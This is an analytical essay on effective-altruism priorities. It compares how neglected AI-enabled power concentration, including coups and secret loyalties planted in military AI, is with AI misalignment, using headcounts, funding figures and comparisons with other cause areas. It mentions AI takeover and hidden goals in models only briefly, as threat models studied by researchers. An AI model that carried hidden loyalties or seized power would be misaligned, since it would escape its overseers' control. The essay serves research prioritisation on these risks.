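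Organisations may still be more cautious than the law requires. In the discussion under *Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*, a commenter claimed that the Centre for Effective Altruism had cited charity law for allowing no talks or events on democracy at its February 2026 conference in San Francisco. The commenter suspected that the organisers really feared the Trump administration, but said that a member of the Centre's staff thought the policy came more from haste than from strategy. Nobody in that discussion confirmed the claim on the Centre's behalf. Some attendees held a separate event on democracy, which the commenter said was well attended.

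Keeping access to officials is a better reason for caution. As one participant in Rendall's thread put it, effective altruists "have to work with whoever wins". An adviser on pandemics or AI needs officials to be willing to talk after every election. People who want government jobs face the same problem. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, which Stein-Perlman (2025) shared on behalf of an unnamed author, advised people who might work in a Republican administration to think carefully before giving to Democrats. American political donations are public, so an employer can look them up years later.

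This reason also applies to some research. A researcher who names a sitting official as a would-be autocrat would probably lose access to that official's colleagues, but one who reports on how anyone could plant a secret loyalty in a military system probably wouldn't. People who build safeguards often need to stay neutral between the parties to do their job well. A law against military AI that obeys one person will be easier to pass, and harder to repeal, if both parties support it. That is a good reason for its advocates not to campaign for candidates, but it isn't a reason to drop the law.

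Campaigns also already have a lot of money. A participant in *Is American democracy at risk*, a 2025 discussion, recalled that Kamala Harris's presidential campaign had raised about $2 billion. A $1 million donation would have increased that by 0.05%. The participant thought the campaign lacked talent more than money, and could have used more people who were good with evidence. Others doubted that effective altruists had much political talent to offer.

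### Whether the norm affected AI priorities

The best first-hand testimony comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021). He wrote that influential rationalists had for a time deliberately avoided discussing whose values powerful AI would serve. They feared that the question would provoke companies and governments into competing for control. Critch admitted that he had sometimes avoided it too. He quoted Yudkowsky, who recalled defending a fragile sense of common purpose whenever somebody "sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" ("Friendly" AI was an older term for aligned AI.)

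This is good evidence that some people kept quiet about power on purpose. But they did so because they feared starting a race, which is different from fearing that politics spoils reasoning. Their reason also applies to a period before Elon Musk became involved in AI, when this small community produced a large share of public discussion of advanced AI. By 2021, Critch thought staying silent could no longer prevent anything, because governments and companies were already competing.

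Around 2010 to 2013, when Critch told other graduate students that AI might threaten humanity's existence, they often asked who would get to decide how safe it should be. The question usually took the conversation away from the danger, and he learned to resist people who asked it. By 2015 he had come to think the question mattered for preventing catastrophe, and others then resisted him in the same way. He suspected that Yudkowsky's essay contributed to this resistance. He counted 32 posts that cited the essay and had scores of at least 32. He suggested that people who doubted they could stay reasonable about politics might have avoided thinking about it at all, and that those who disliked political argument might have felt especially at home on LessWrong. He labelled this part as observation and speculation.

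Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that Critch had combined two activities, thinking about how conflict affects everyone's chances of a good outcome and trying to change who holds power. Christiano thought the community did a lot of the first. He guessed that 10% to 20% of its work dealt with several AI systems or several groups of people, compared with under 2% of the papers at the 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He agreed that the community mostly avoided trying to shift power, and said he had chosen to favour work that benefits everyone.

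Critch accepted that the community thought more about these subjects than the average AI researcher, but considered that the wrong comparison. He argued that the people who shape the future are unusually skilled at gaining and using power, and that the community understood them poorly. He believed many members feared manipulation, and that this fear had spread from political action to thinking about politics.

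Their disagreement leaves it unclear how much the norm reduced work on AI-enabled power concentration. Christiano's percentages include technical work on bargaining between AI systems, which may have little to do with dictators. Critch was describing his own experience, and he had spent years trying to get people to work on a topic he considered neglected. The norm can't have stopped everyone from discussing the topic, because Karnofsky wrote about misuse by authoritarians in 2016 and Dafoe about totalitarianism in 2018. It more plausibly affected which topics people felt comfortable raising on LessWrong, and so which problems newcomers heard about first.

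Surveys show that members had political opinions, so a lack of them doesn't explain the silence. In 2024, about 70% of effective altruists who answered a community survey leaned left and 4.5% leaned right. LessWrong's readers were more mixed. In a 2023 survey, 32% called themselves liberals, 25% libertarians and 22% social democrats. Some effective altruists also wanted the movement to work on politics. In an earlier year, Rethink Priorities, which runs the annual survey of effective altruists, asked what other causes should be priorities. Among the 442 answers it could classify, the most common, apart from a miscellaneous group, were protecting democracy from authoritarianism and improving institutions. People who answer an optional question may have stronger views than those who skip it, so these answers don't show what most members wanted.

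The 2024 figures also strengthen the practical case for restraint. If members posted freely about candidates, left-leaning authors would outnumber right-leaning ones by about 16 to one (70/4.5), and outsiders would soon see the forum as partisan. If the same community then sent a Republican official a proposal to limit presidential control of military AI, the official might well assume it was a Democratic plan.

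### Elections in 2022 and since

Some effective altruists did support candidates. The best-known case was in 2022, when Carrick Flynn, who had written about AI policy with Bostrom and Dafoe, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. A super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with the candidate, had spent more than $10 million on his behalf. Its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who also funded effective altruist causes and was later convicted of fraud.

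An answer under *Has EA given up on politics* says that Flynn's connection to effective altruism hurt him because critics linked the movement to billionaires and the technology industry. This supports the worry about reputation, although one defeat can't show whether the damage came more from the movement or from the amount of money. The same answer points out that Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, has given repeatedly and heavily to Democrats. Another answer suggests that people who work in politics for effective altruist reasons usually don't advertise this. If so, the movement is more political than it looks on public forums.

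AI companies and investors have since brought far more money into elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. The EA Forum's *Electoral politics* page lists an October 2025 appeal by Eric Neyman for donations to Bores, who Neyman said wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, set up a rival network, Public First, with a committee for each party. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

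Supporting candidates in both parties comes close to what LintzA recommends, which is that most of the community stay nonpartisan but that each side have some openly partisan people, as successful lobbies do. The spending also weakens one advantage of misalignment as a subject. If well-funded committees fight over AI safety laws at every election, those laws will become another issue with many people pushing on each side. So far the committees disagree mainly about how strictly to regulate AI, not about which party should govern, so it may still be possible to keep the issue from becoming partisan.

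### Whether to fund the defence of American democracy

Effective altruists had proposed work on democracy for years before it became a common subject among them. *Destabilization of the United States* (2024) reports that its author submitted the idea to Open Philanthropy in 2022 and wished that as many people had mobilised then as in 2024. In Germany, the donation adviser Effektiv Spenden started a fund to defend democracy. *Introducing the Effektiv Spenden "Defending Democracy" fund* (Schienle, 2024) explains that a news report about a secret far-right meeting had recently brought more than two million Germans out to demonstrate.

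The blogger Ozy makes the most forceful recent case for spending on elections in *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025). Ozy argues that President Trump tried to overturn the election he lost in 2020, and has since put loyalists in posts meant to be independent, defied court orders and punished people who investigated him. Ozy also argues that American democracy matters to people elsewhere, because the United States protects shipping and sets an example that constrains other governments. For people who care about AI safety, Ozy recommends giving to Bores and to Scott Wiener in California.

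Ozy also disputes the claim that campaign money is crowded. Federal law limits a donor to $7,000 per candidate, half for the primary and half for the general election, so Moskovitz can give a candidate no more than a well-paid lawyer can. Coefficient Giving could fill a small charity's funding gap by itself, but filling a campaign's takes many donors. Moskovitz could fund a super PAC instead, but Ozy thinks money goes further when the candidate spends it, because candidates get cheaper advertising and can follow a single plan.

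This is a good reply on neglectedness, but it leaves tractability unsettled. Ozy admits that nobody knows how much it costs to change a vote. One reader was convinced by the case for electing Democrats, but objected that it never compares giving a dollar to a candidate with spending it on malaria nets or AI safety. Some people also reject the premise. A participant in *Is American democracy at risk* thought it extremely unlikely that Trump would seek a third term or openly defy a court, and added that challenging his actions in court was not particularly neglected.

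Alene, an effective altruist who worries about animals, makes the clearest case against making democracy a top priority. She sees crowds protesting for democracy a few blocks from her home, and her relatives and former law school classmates all care about it. She calls it "one of the least neglected causes I can imagine". Hardly anyone works on animal welfare, and effective altruists make up a large share of those who do. Her argument is persuasive because it accounts for the work the movement would give up as well as the work it would add. If effective altruists left animal welfare, few people would replace them. In 2016, someone could have made the same argument about the handful of people working on misalignment.

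A reply to Alene points out that effective altruists can improve how other people spend their money. Climate change isn't neglected, but the movement's climate adviser, Giving Green, has directed $56 million, probably most of it from donors outside the movement. Power for Democracies now recommends democracy charities in the same way. A crowded field helps such advisers because there is more money to redirect.

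Ozy and Alene both write about American democracy in general, so neither argument can settle whether people should work on AI-enabled power concentration. The protesters Alene writes about may stop a president who wants to ignore an election result, but few of them are checking military AI for secret loyalties. Someone could fully accept her argument and still think this narrower work is neglected.

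Even a safeguard that names no party can become partisan, because it restricts whoever holds office now. *The Most Neglected Intervention in Effective Altruism* proposes approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, as a reform that appeals to left and right. But its author also hopes that the reform's supporters will win in 2026 and prevent unified authoritarian control, which gives the party in power an obvious reason to distrust the reform. Writing a safeguard now but having it take effect in January 2029, when the next presidential term begins, could reduce this problem. Neither party knows who will hold office then, so each has some reason to want limits. The safeguard would not restrain the current president, so this approach suits people who expect the danger to come later.

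## The case that AI-enabled power concentration was more neglected

Some AI risk researchers accept that many people work on political power but still think misalignment was the more crowded problem. They compare misalignment only with AI-enabled power concentration, which they find very few people work on.

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on AI-enabled coups. Davidson introduced it by calling the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize power, but "much more neglected". He thought the case for working on coups would be strong even if a takeover by humans were only a tenth as bad as one by AI. If returns to work on each problem are logarithmic and the two kinds of takeover are equally likely and tractable, he is right as long as misalignment receives more than ten times the resources.

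Hadshar later wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration and announced it in a forum post, *New 80k problem profile*. A grant-maker at Coefficient Giving replied that the risk seemed at least as large as AI takeover, and doubted that these communities' historical choice to focus more on misalignment had "held up". This was one employee's opinion, but Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

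### Counting people

80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen specialists. They work at "a handful of organisations", and not all of them work on the problem full time. The profile names six organisations that have researched it or are interested in it: Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, Forethought, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. The count covers people 80,000 Hours had heard of, so it could miss a law professor who studies emergency powers and military AI without calling the subject power concentration. It also isn't independent of the 2025 report, since Hadshar worked on both. The profile now links to a 2026 interview but still gives the same count.

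The 80,000 Hours careers guide estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and puts the number for many other AI risks "in the tens". The figure of 1,000 is plausible. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated about 600 technical staff by listing organisations and making "an intuitive guess" for each, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years had all risen since the 2022 edition, and suggested that the current figure might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. The author replied that part of the rise came from using a simpler method.

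Alignment is about 33 times as crowded if "a few dozen" means 30 (1,000/30), and about 17 times as crowded if it means 60. Both ratios exceed Davidson's tenfold threshold.

However, some people appear in both counts. The field growth analysis lists Apollo Research with 19 technical safety staff and Redwood Research with 10, and 80,000 Hours includes both among its six organisations. The same analysis also lists Forethought, with eight staff, and Formation Research, whose two staff study how power could become permanently locked in. If ten of the 30 specialists are also among the 1,000, the overlap barely changes the larger number, but a third of the smaller field are people others would call AI safety researchers.

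### Counting money

As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round for work on AI-enabled power concentration, the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, though more money was available privately. The institute invited proposals in 2024, offered up to $4 million in total, and funded 13 projects for up to three years each. That averages at most about $300,000 per project. Hilton estimated that around $50 million was spent on all AI risk work in 2020 alone.

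Several of the 13 projects have little to do with anyone seizing a state. One team is building a system that would let news organisations and other data owners charge AI companies for each query. The newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup are investigating who controls AI development and how AI companies lobby legislators. This work may well reduce the power of large companies, but the people doing it probably aren't among the few dozen specialists. 80,000 Hours therefore seems to have defined the field more broadly when it counted money than when it counted people.

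A slightly wider definition of the field would include other funding too. From November 2024, the European AI & Society Fund (*AI & Market Power*) supported eight teams, totalling 14 people, to investigate how Microsoft, Amazon and Google dominate the AI market. Counting these fellows would increase a field of 30 people by almost half. Granted AI (2026), a blog on grant-seeking, reports that a $500 million coalition called Humanity AI made its first $18 million of grants in May 2026 for work on AI's effects on democratic society, and that none of it went to technical safety organisations. If the report is accurate, those first grants are more than four times the 2024 round.

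Specialist funding has grown as well. Until February 2026, Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered newcomers money, expert advice and help with setting up projects. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, followed with a larger call, *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, 2026. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year across twelve areas, so two $2 million grants would match the whole 2024 round in one year. It also offered to pay individuals, such as law professors and former military officers, for around three months while they moved into the field. In *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, the Longview programme officer who launched the call wrote that extreme power concentration might be one of the "most important and neglected problems the world faces".

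If these efforts succeed, the claim of greater neglect will weaken. The Coefficient Giving grant-maker hoped to see ten times as many people doing useful work on the risk by 2027. If there were 300 specialists in power concentration and the number of people working on alignment did not grow, the ratio of alignment workers to these specialists would fall from 33 to about 3.

### How the boundary decides the answer

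The ratio of 33 leaves out everyone who works on political power in general. Let D be the number of specialists in AI-enabled power concentration, B the number of people who work on political power in general, and s the relevant share of that general work. The effort on the problem is then

D + s·B.

Suppose D is 30 and B is 100,000. The value for B is illustrative but not unreasonable, since one association of political scientists has more than 10,000 members and B also includes people in many other professions. The table compares the result with 1,000 people working on alignment.

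| Relevant share (s) | Effort on AI-enabled power concentration | Comparison with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 workers | 33 times less crowded |
| 0.1% | 130 workers | 8 times less crowded |
| 0.97% | 1,000 workers | equally crowded |
| 10% | 10,030 workers | 10 times more crowded |
| 100% | 100,030 workers | 100 times more crowded |

With the same headcounts and correct arithmetic, the problem looks extremely neglected if you ignore general work on power and extremely crowded if you count all of it. The two risks are equally crowded when s, the useful share of that general work, is about 1%, or 20 hours of a 2,000-hour working year for each of the 100,000 people. Davidson's tenfold margin requires s to be under 0.07%, because 70 workers' worth of useful general work would be enough to remove that margin.

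The size of B matters less than it appears to, because only the product s·B enters the sum. If B were a million, the break-even share would be about 0.1%, but reaching it would still require all the general work on power to do as much against AI-enabled power concentration as 970 specialists would.

The break-even point was much lower when people first chose between these risks. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working on AI risk in 2017. Even if there were 100 people working on alignment and nobody specialising in AI-enabled power concentration, general work equal to 100 full-time specialists would have made the two problems equally crowded. That is 0.1% of the same 100,000 people. The growth of alignment research has therefore strengthened the critics' case. Someone can agree with Davidson about 2025 and still think that the people who chose misalignment in 2016 were right about which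 problem was less crowded.

### Estimating the relevant share

Critics of the early focus on misalignment don't claim that the share is zero. In an 80,000 Hours interview released in March 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar why existing work on antitrust, taxation and misinformation couldn't expand to cover AI-enabled power concentration. Hadshar answered that work against other kinds of power concentration "is relevant and helpful here". So the dispute is about whether the share is closer to a hundredth of a percent or to several percent.

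Sharing methods with research on AI-enabled coups isn't enough to make political science count as work on that problem, just as using mathematics doesn't make every mathematician an alignment researcher. Political scientists and specialists in AI-enabled coups both study past coups and ask whose cooperation the plotters needed, so political scientists are good recruits. But a study of party finance doesn't protect anyone from a disloyal military AI just because its author could have studied military AI instead.

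Citations are better evidence, because they show that somebody used the work. The 80,000 Hours profile cites Haggard and Kaufman on how democracies slide into dictatorship, and Singh's argument that coup plotters win by stopping others from coordinating against them, so general scholarship has clearly helped. But citations show how useful past research has been, and a newcomer needs to know how much current work will reduce what is left for specialists to do. Citations also miss much of what judges and election officials do, because their work is seldom cited.

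Researchers could survey organisations about how much staff time they spend on threats from AI. This would be simple, but the figure would be too low because it would miss general protections, such as whistleblower laws, that weren't written with AI in mind.

The most informative method is to list the safeguards people need and ask which would exist without specialists. Hadshar began this in the interview. She expected that existing efforts would not produce AI systems trained to follow the law, audits for secret loyalties, or security against insiders who tamper with a company's models. She expected some progress on how governments deploy AI, but thought most people working on it focused on particular deployments rather than extreme risks.

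Her list probably understates the overlap a little. AI companies already have commercial reasons to secure their models, although a system that keeps out thieves may not stop a chief executive from tampering. Longview Philanthropy says most of its twelve areas "already have active research communities", which gives more support to the other side. For example, arms control experts work on autonomous weapons, and privacy lawyers work on surveillance. Longview wants those communities to take seriously the prospect of much more capable AI. On weapons, it would rather fund work on how future autonomous forces could concentrate power than work on current disputes about human control and the laws of war. It also says too few people work directly on the whole problem.

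The relevant share may also fall over time. In the interview, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed for human speed will work at AI speed. A court that takes six months to rule on an emergency order is useful against a president who needs years to take over the civil service, but much less useful if AI systems can replace the civil service in weeks. If the share fell from 2% now to 0.2% later, then even if nobody changed jobs, AI-enabled power concentration would go from twice as crowded as alignment is today to about a quarter as crowded.

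### The overlap with alignment research

Alignment researchers may be a more important omission from D than political scientists. 80,000 Hours points out that alignment audits help against both risks. If a tenth of the work by 1,000 alignment researchers also helps against power concentration, it adds the equivalent of 100 people to the 30 specialists. Alignment is then about eight times as crowded as power concentration, rather than 33 times, even if political scientists contribute nothing.

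Some projects would be hard to assign to only one field. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability*, a call for proposals, seeks ways for AI systems and people to coordinate without giving all power to "a single model, lab, or government". A method that kept all three from gaining such power would count as work on both misalignment and power concentration.

Hadshar reports in a forum post that some people see no meaningful distinction between human and AI takeover and treat both as forms of power concentration. For them, alignment researchers count as working on power concentration, so it makes little sense to ask which risk is more neglected. They can still ask which projects are neglected, and by that measure an audit for secret loyalties may be a better choice than another study of a popular alignment method.

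### Applying the same test to misalignment

If constitutional lawyers count as working on AI-enabled coups, then researchers in fields close to alignment should count as working on misalignment. 80,000 Hours puts the number of researchers working on the most advanced AI at under 10,000. Many of them try to make models follow instructions, since customers won't pay for models that don't. If a tenth of the work of 10,000 such researchers helps against misalignment, that adds the equivalent of 1,000 people and doubles the field.

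Engineers who test the software in aircraft, hospitals and banks have also thought for decades about systems that do something nobody intended. Suppose, again as an illustration, that there are a million of them and 1% of their work applies to misalignment. They add the equivalent of 10,000 people, which brings misalignment to 12,000, compared with 1,030 for power concentration at the same 1% share. Misalignment is then about 12 times as crowded. Someone who used a broad boundary for power concentration and a narrow one for misalignment would find almost the opposite.

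A defender has good reason to expect more of the general work to carry over to power concentration than to misalignment. A legislature's control of the budget restrains a ruler whether soldiers or machines carry out the orders, while ordinary software testing may reveal little about the goals that an AI system acquires in training. But the defender has to make this argument about particular kinds of work, and can't just define one problem broadly and the other narrowly.

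### The objection that narrowing creates neglect

Defenders of the early priority have a strong reply to the count of a few dozen specialists, which is that any problem, including alignment, looks neglected if you define it narrowly enough. The 2025 field growth analysis lists eight staff at active organisations devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. It lists one researcher under the safety of brain-like AI. By headcount alone, brain-like AI safety is 30 times as neglected as AI-enabled power concentration, yet few people would conclude that it should come first.

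In the formula, narrowing a problem is harmless as long as its scale shrinks too. If alignment has value V and R workers, and we split it into n equal parts with R/n workers each, an extra worker on one part adds

(V/n) / (R/n) = V / R,

which is the same as before. Narrowing creates false neglect when someone counts the workers on one part and keeps the scale of the whole. A narrow problem deserves extra attention only if its share of the workers is smaller than its share of the stakes.

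The critics mostly pass this test. Davidson estimates the importance of AI-enabled coups, not of tyranny throughout history, and Hadshar's profile uses the same narrow problem for both its scale and its headcount. If they are right that the stakes are close to those of AI takeover, the narrow definition hasn't inflated their case. Their comparison with alignment as a whole is less fair. A newcomer to alignment can also choose an area where few people work, so the best opportunities in AI-enabled power concentration should be compared with the best ones in alignment, not with the average of 1,000 jobs.

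Basic research on power concentration seems to be missing. An applicant on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, says the field lacks detailed models of how today's systems could lead to entrenched control. Applicants have an incentive to say this, but Hadshar, who had already written her profile, also found surprisingly little analysis of how AI could damage people's ability to understand events and coordinate.

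### A rule for drawing boundaries

Funders already use different rules to decide which projects fall within the field. The Future of Life Institute discouraged projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms". Longview Philanthropy asks for work on a specific mechanism by which AI could concentrate power, or on a defence against it, and accepts defences that aren't specific to AI. A project to strengthen a legislature's defence committee might qualify for Longview's money but probably not for the institute's. Each rule makes sense for a grant-maker who wants to avoid paying for work that others would fund. But using the institute's rule to count the people working on the problem would make the relevant share almost zero by definition.

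A fairer way to count the people working on each problem is to start with a description of the disaster rather than with a profession. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, for example, breaks the danger into components, which include an actor gaining a lopsided advantage from AI and the majority losing power as a result. For misalignment, the description might be that AI systems pursue unintended goals and people can no longer correct them. The same description should then determine both the scale of the problem and who counts as working on it.

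A person's work should count only to the extent that a specialist would otherwise have to do it. Estimates of scale normally allow for the protection that courts and legislatures provide, and Davidson was presumably judging the danger that remains with those institutions in place. Treating their ordinary work as a reason to consider the problem less neglected would therefore subtract the same protection twice. A judge who hears tax cases helps to maintain the rule of law but doesn't reduce the work of someone auditing military AI. An official who writes procurement rules against military AI being loyal to individuals does part of the specialist's job. Applied to misalignment, the same rule would exclude most tests of banking software and include the work of an engineer at an AI company who finds hidden goals in models.

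Whoever counts the people working on each risk should also set the rule for whom to include before seeing the totals, and use the same rule for both risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, followed roughly this order when it measured the American AI workforce. It defined AI development jobs as those that need specialised skills and directly contribute to building AI systems, then trained a classifier to find them in job postings from 2010 to 2026. Researchers comparing the two risks could take a random sample of people from each wider field and have assessors judge their work by a written rule, without telling the assessors which risk the researchers hope to favour.

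The sample would have to be large because the break-even share is small. If two people in a sample of 200 did relevant work full time, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6%. AI-enabled power concentration could then be anywhere from about a seventh as crowded as alignment to more than three times as crowded. If nobody in a sample of 1,000 did such work full time, the share would very probably be under 0.4%, and alignment would then be at least twice as crowded.

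## Whether biosecurity, cybersecurity and political power were judged alike

Several of the risks that effective altruists chose to work on belong to large fields. Governments spend over a hundred billion dollars a year on disease outbreaks, and companies employ millions of people to protect computer systems. Effective altruists still made pandemics a priority, and later encouraged people to train in computer security. A critic can fairly ask why having many political scientists should count against work on political power when the number of epidemiologists didn't count against work on pandemics.

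Whether this was a double standard depends on how funders and advisers counted the people already working in each field. They could count everyone, count only specialists, or estimate how much of the general work was relevant to the risk. 80,000 Hours has used all three methods, for different risks.

### Biosecurity

Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (March 2016) named two focus areas, advanced AI and biosecurity. The US government was already spending billions of dollars a year on biodefence, so Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to work on some subjects that had large budgets. 80,000 Hours had been writing about catastrophic pandemics since 2014, arguing that a major pandemic arises every few decades and that the world was doing little to prepare for the next one.

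80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that American spending on biodefence grew from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. It also cites an estimate that the world spends around $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. Hilton's figure for all work on AI risk in 2020 was around $50 million, so on these totals work on pandemics appears to receive about 2,600 times as much money.

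80,000 Hours doesn't use total biosecurity spending when it ranks problems. It argues that most of the money would not help against a new engineered disease, because it pays for things like vaccines against known diseases and defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert, weighted the spending by its relevance to the worst pandemics and arrived at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. 80,000 Hours thinks that less than $100 million goes to the projects that would do most against them.

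Lewis's estimate implies that between 0.8% and 8% of the broad spending is relevant. The narrowest figure implies less than 0.1%. If returns are logarithmic, someone who uses $100 million as the estimate of current spending would value the next dollar 1,300 times as highly as someone who uses $130 billion. 80,000 Hours used a figure in between, "probably under $10 billion", and concluded that the problem was neglected.

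The risk from mirror life helps explain why the narrowest figure is so small. Mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, so immune systems might fail to stop them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including many who had been working towards creating them, warned that they could cause a global catastrophe. A hospital's preparations for influenza do almost nothing to prevent this. But a stockpile of good protective equipment works against both natural and engineered viruses, so Lewis's range is a fairer measure than the narrowest figure.

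### Cybersecurity

The computer security industry is larger still. ISC2, a professional association, estimated in 2019 that about 2.8 million people worked in it. That June, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote on the EA Forum that security expertise could be crucial for reducing catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, and that too few security experts were focused on those risks. They thought it more likely than not that dozens of security jobs focused on those risks would exist within ten years.

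Their evidence came from hiring, not from an estimate of how much of the industry's work was relevant or how many people already specialised in protecting advanced AI. Open Philanthropy and some of its grantees had found it difficult to recruit security professionals who weren't already motivated by catastrophic risk, partly because so many other employers wanted them. A small problem within a large industry can therefore be short of people, since the banks and software companies that trained the experts also outbid other employers for them.

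This reasoning treats the broad field as a source of recruits. A security engineer at a bank has useful skills, but she does nothing to stop a thief from copying an AI company's models until she changes jobs. Someone who accepts Zabel and Muehlhauser's argument can't consistently dismiss AI-enabled power concentration just because many political scientists have relevant training. They could still dismiss it if those scholars' current work already reduced the risk.

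### Nuclear weapons and climate change

Nuclear security has a large official budget but receives very little charitable money. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* estimates quality-adjusted spending at around $1 billion a year, of which philanthropists supply only about $30 million. 80,000 Hours infers from the low philanthropic figure that there are probably good opportunities nobody has taken, and rates the problem "Recommended", one step below its highest priorities.

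Charitable funding fell when the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest donors, decided to leave. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, points out that the chief executives of three American arms manufacturers together earned twice as much as the remaining total in 2021. Toma (2022) expected new donors to replace part of the loss, leaving a gap of around $5 million a year after 2023, but thought the field would be highly neglected even if someone filled that gap. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought the field worth considering for smaller donors and observed that it was getting less philanthropic attention than AI safety.

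Government and charitable money can fund different work, which is the best reason to look at them separately. A defence ministry that maintains warheads is unlikely to pay for research arguing that it should have fewer of them. Founders Pledge also narrows the problem, arguing that the harm from nuclear war rises faster than the size of the war, so donors should concentrate on exchanges between the great powers.

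Heavy spending counted more clearly against prioritizing climate change. 80,000 Hours reports $6 billion to $10 billion a year in climate philanthropy, and about $1.6 trillion in climate finance of all kinds. It compares the larger figure with under $10 billion for worst-case pandemics, which makes climate funding look at least 160 times as large.

That comparison isn't fair, because 80,000 Hours reduced the pandemic figure to the relevant part and left the climate figure whole. The $1.6 trillion includes solar farms and batteries that investors fund for profit. The ratio of total spending in the two fields is about 12 ($1.6 trillion/$130 billion). A chart in the same article leaves out private finance and gives climate change $100 billion, ten times the amount for pandemics. In a note, 80,000 Hours claims only that catastrophic biological risk is at least five times more neglected than climate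 change, and the evidence supports this.

There is also a good reason not to narrow climate change to its worst case, as one does with pandemics. Closing a coal power station lowers the chance of both moderate and extreme warming. Nearly all work on emissions therefore helps against the worst case, whereas a vaccine for a known disease may be useless against a new one.

Crowdedness was only part of the case against prioritising climate change. 80,000 Hours also thinks climate change will do enormous damage but probably won't end civilisation. For example, if the world economy grows by 2.5% a year, people in 75 years will be about six times as rich as people today, and a climate loss of 30% would still leave them 4.2 times as rich. Even so, 80,000 Hours includes climate change, in last place, on its 2026 list of core problems and leaves out nuclear weapons, although climate change has a budget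 1,600 times as large.

### Great-power war

Advisers do not seem to have set aside political problems as a class, because they still considered war between major powers, which diplomats, soldiers and scholars have worked on for centuries. *Great power conflict*, a reference entry last edited in July 2022, records that 80,000 Hours then rated such war a "potential highest priority area", meaning that it might rank among the top problems after closer study. Clare (2023) carried out that study in a work also titled *Great power conflict*.

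Stephen Clare did count the crowd. The current version of the profile, 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, assumes that the US government employs 250,000 people on issues broadly related to such a war and that think tanks and universities employ another 10,000. Clare then guesses that 5% of their effort deals with the specific issues in the profile:

0.05 × 250,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 13,000 people.

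He compares this with an older estimate of 400 people working on existential risks from AI, which makes war about 33 times as crowded. Including other countries could double or triple his total. The ratio depends on the assumed 5%, but that share would have to fall to about 0.15% for the two fields to be equally crowded.

Clare concludes that war is "a lot less neglected" than some other top problems. He still recommends working on it, and it is now fourth among the core problems. He thinks the chance of a great-power war before 2050 is about one in three, and he puts the chance that a war this century seriously damages the long-term future at between 0.05% and 2%.

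He also looks for neglected problems within the crowded one. He writes that people who understand both international relations and AI are "sorely needed", as are people who combine international relations with biosecurity or nuclear security. Readers could also work on managing international crises or controlling nuclear weapons.

Clare mainly doubts that work on great-power war is tractable. Reducing international tension would reduce five risks at once, because great-power war could lead to catastrophe through conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI or future technologies. But he guesses that lowering the chance of war by a given amount is at least ten times harder than lowering a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount. That makes work on war about half as valuable (five divided by ten), so he advises most people to choose a specific risk unless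 they would be two or three times more effective working on war.

80,000 Hours has used a different method for AI-enabled power concentration, counting only a few dozen specialists. Applying Clare's 5% to an illustrative 100,000 people who work on political power would give 5,000, five times as many as now work on alignment. Both methods can be reasonable if the share of people doing relevant work differs between the two fields. Preventing war is an ordinary part of a diplomat's job, whereas few constitutional lawyers work on anything that would stop a disloyal military AI. But 80,000 Hours hasn't published an estimate of the share for political power, so its two counts can't be compared directly.

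### Stable totalitarianism

The idea that a dictatorship might last indefinitely was discussed in the literature on catastrophic risk before most of the institutions in this report existed. In 2008 Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI and one by the economist Bryan Caplan called "The Totalitarian Threat".

Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes ended because foreign armies defeated them or because a dictator's successors loosened control, often after learning how much better people lived elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign armies to face and no better-off neighbours. New technology could also help it watch its citizens, change their behaviour or keep its leader alive longer. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least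 another thousand.

His estimate depended heavily on the number of independent countries. He put the chance at 0.1% if that number didn't fall and at 25% if it fell to one. So he was mainly worried about political unification, and his remedies were to protect individual liberty, teach people about past regimes and oppose merging nations into larger unions. These are familiar political causes with many supporters, so someone who read the chapter in 2008 could reasonably have thought that a small group of programmers had little to add.

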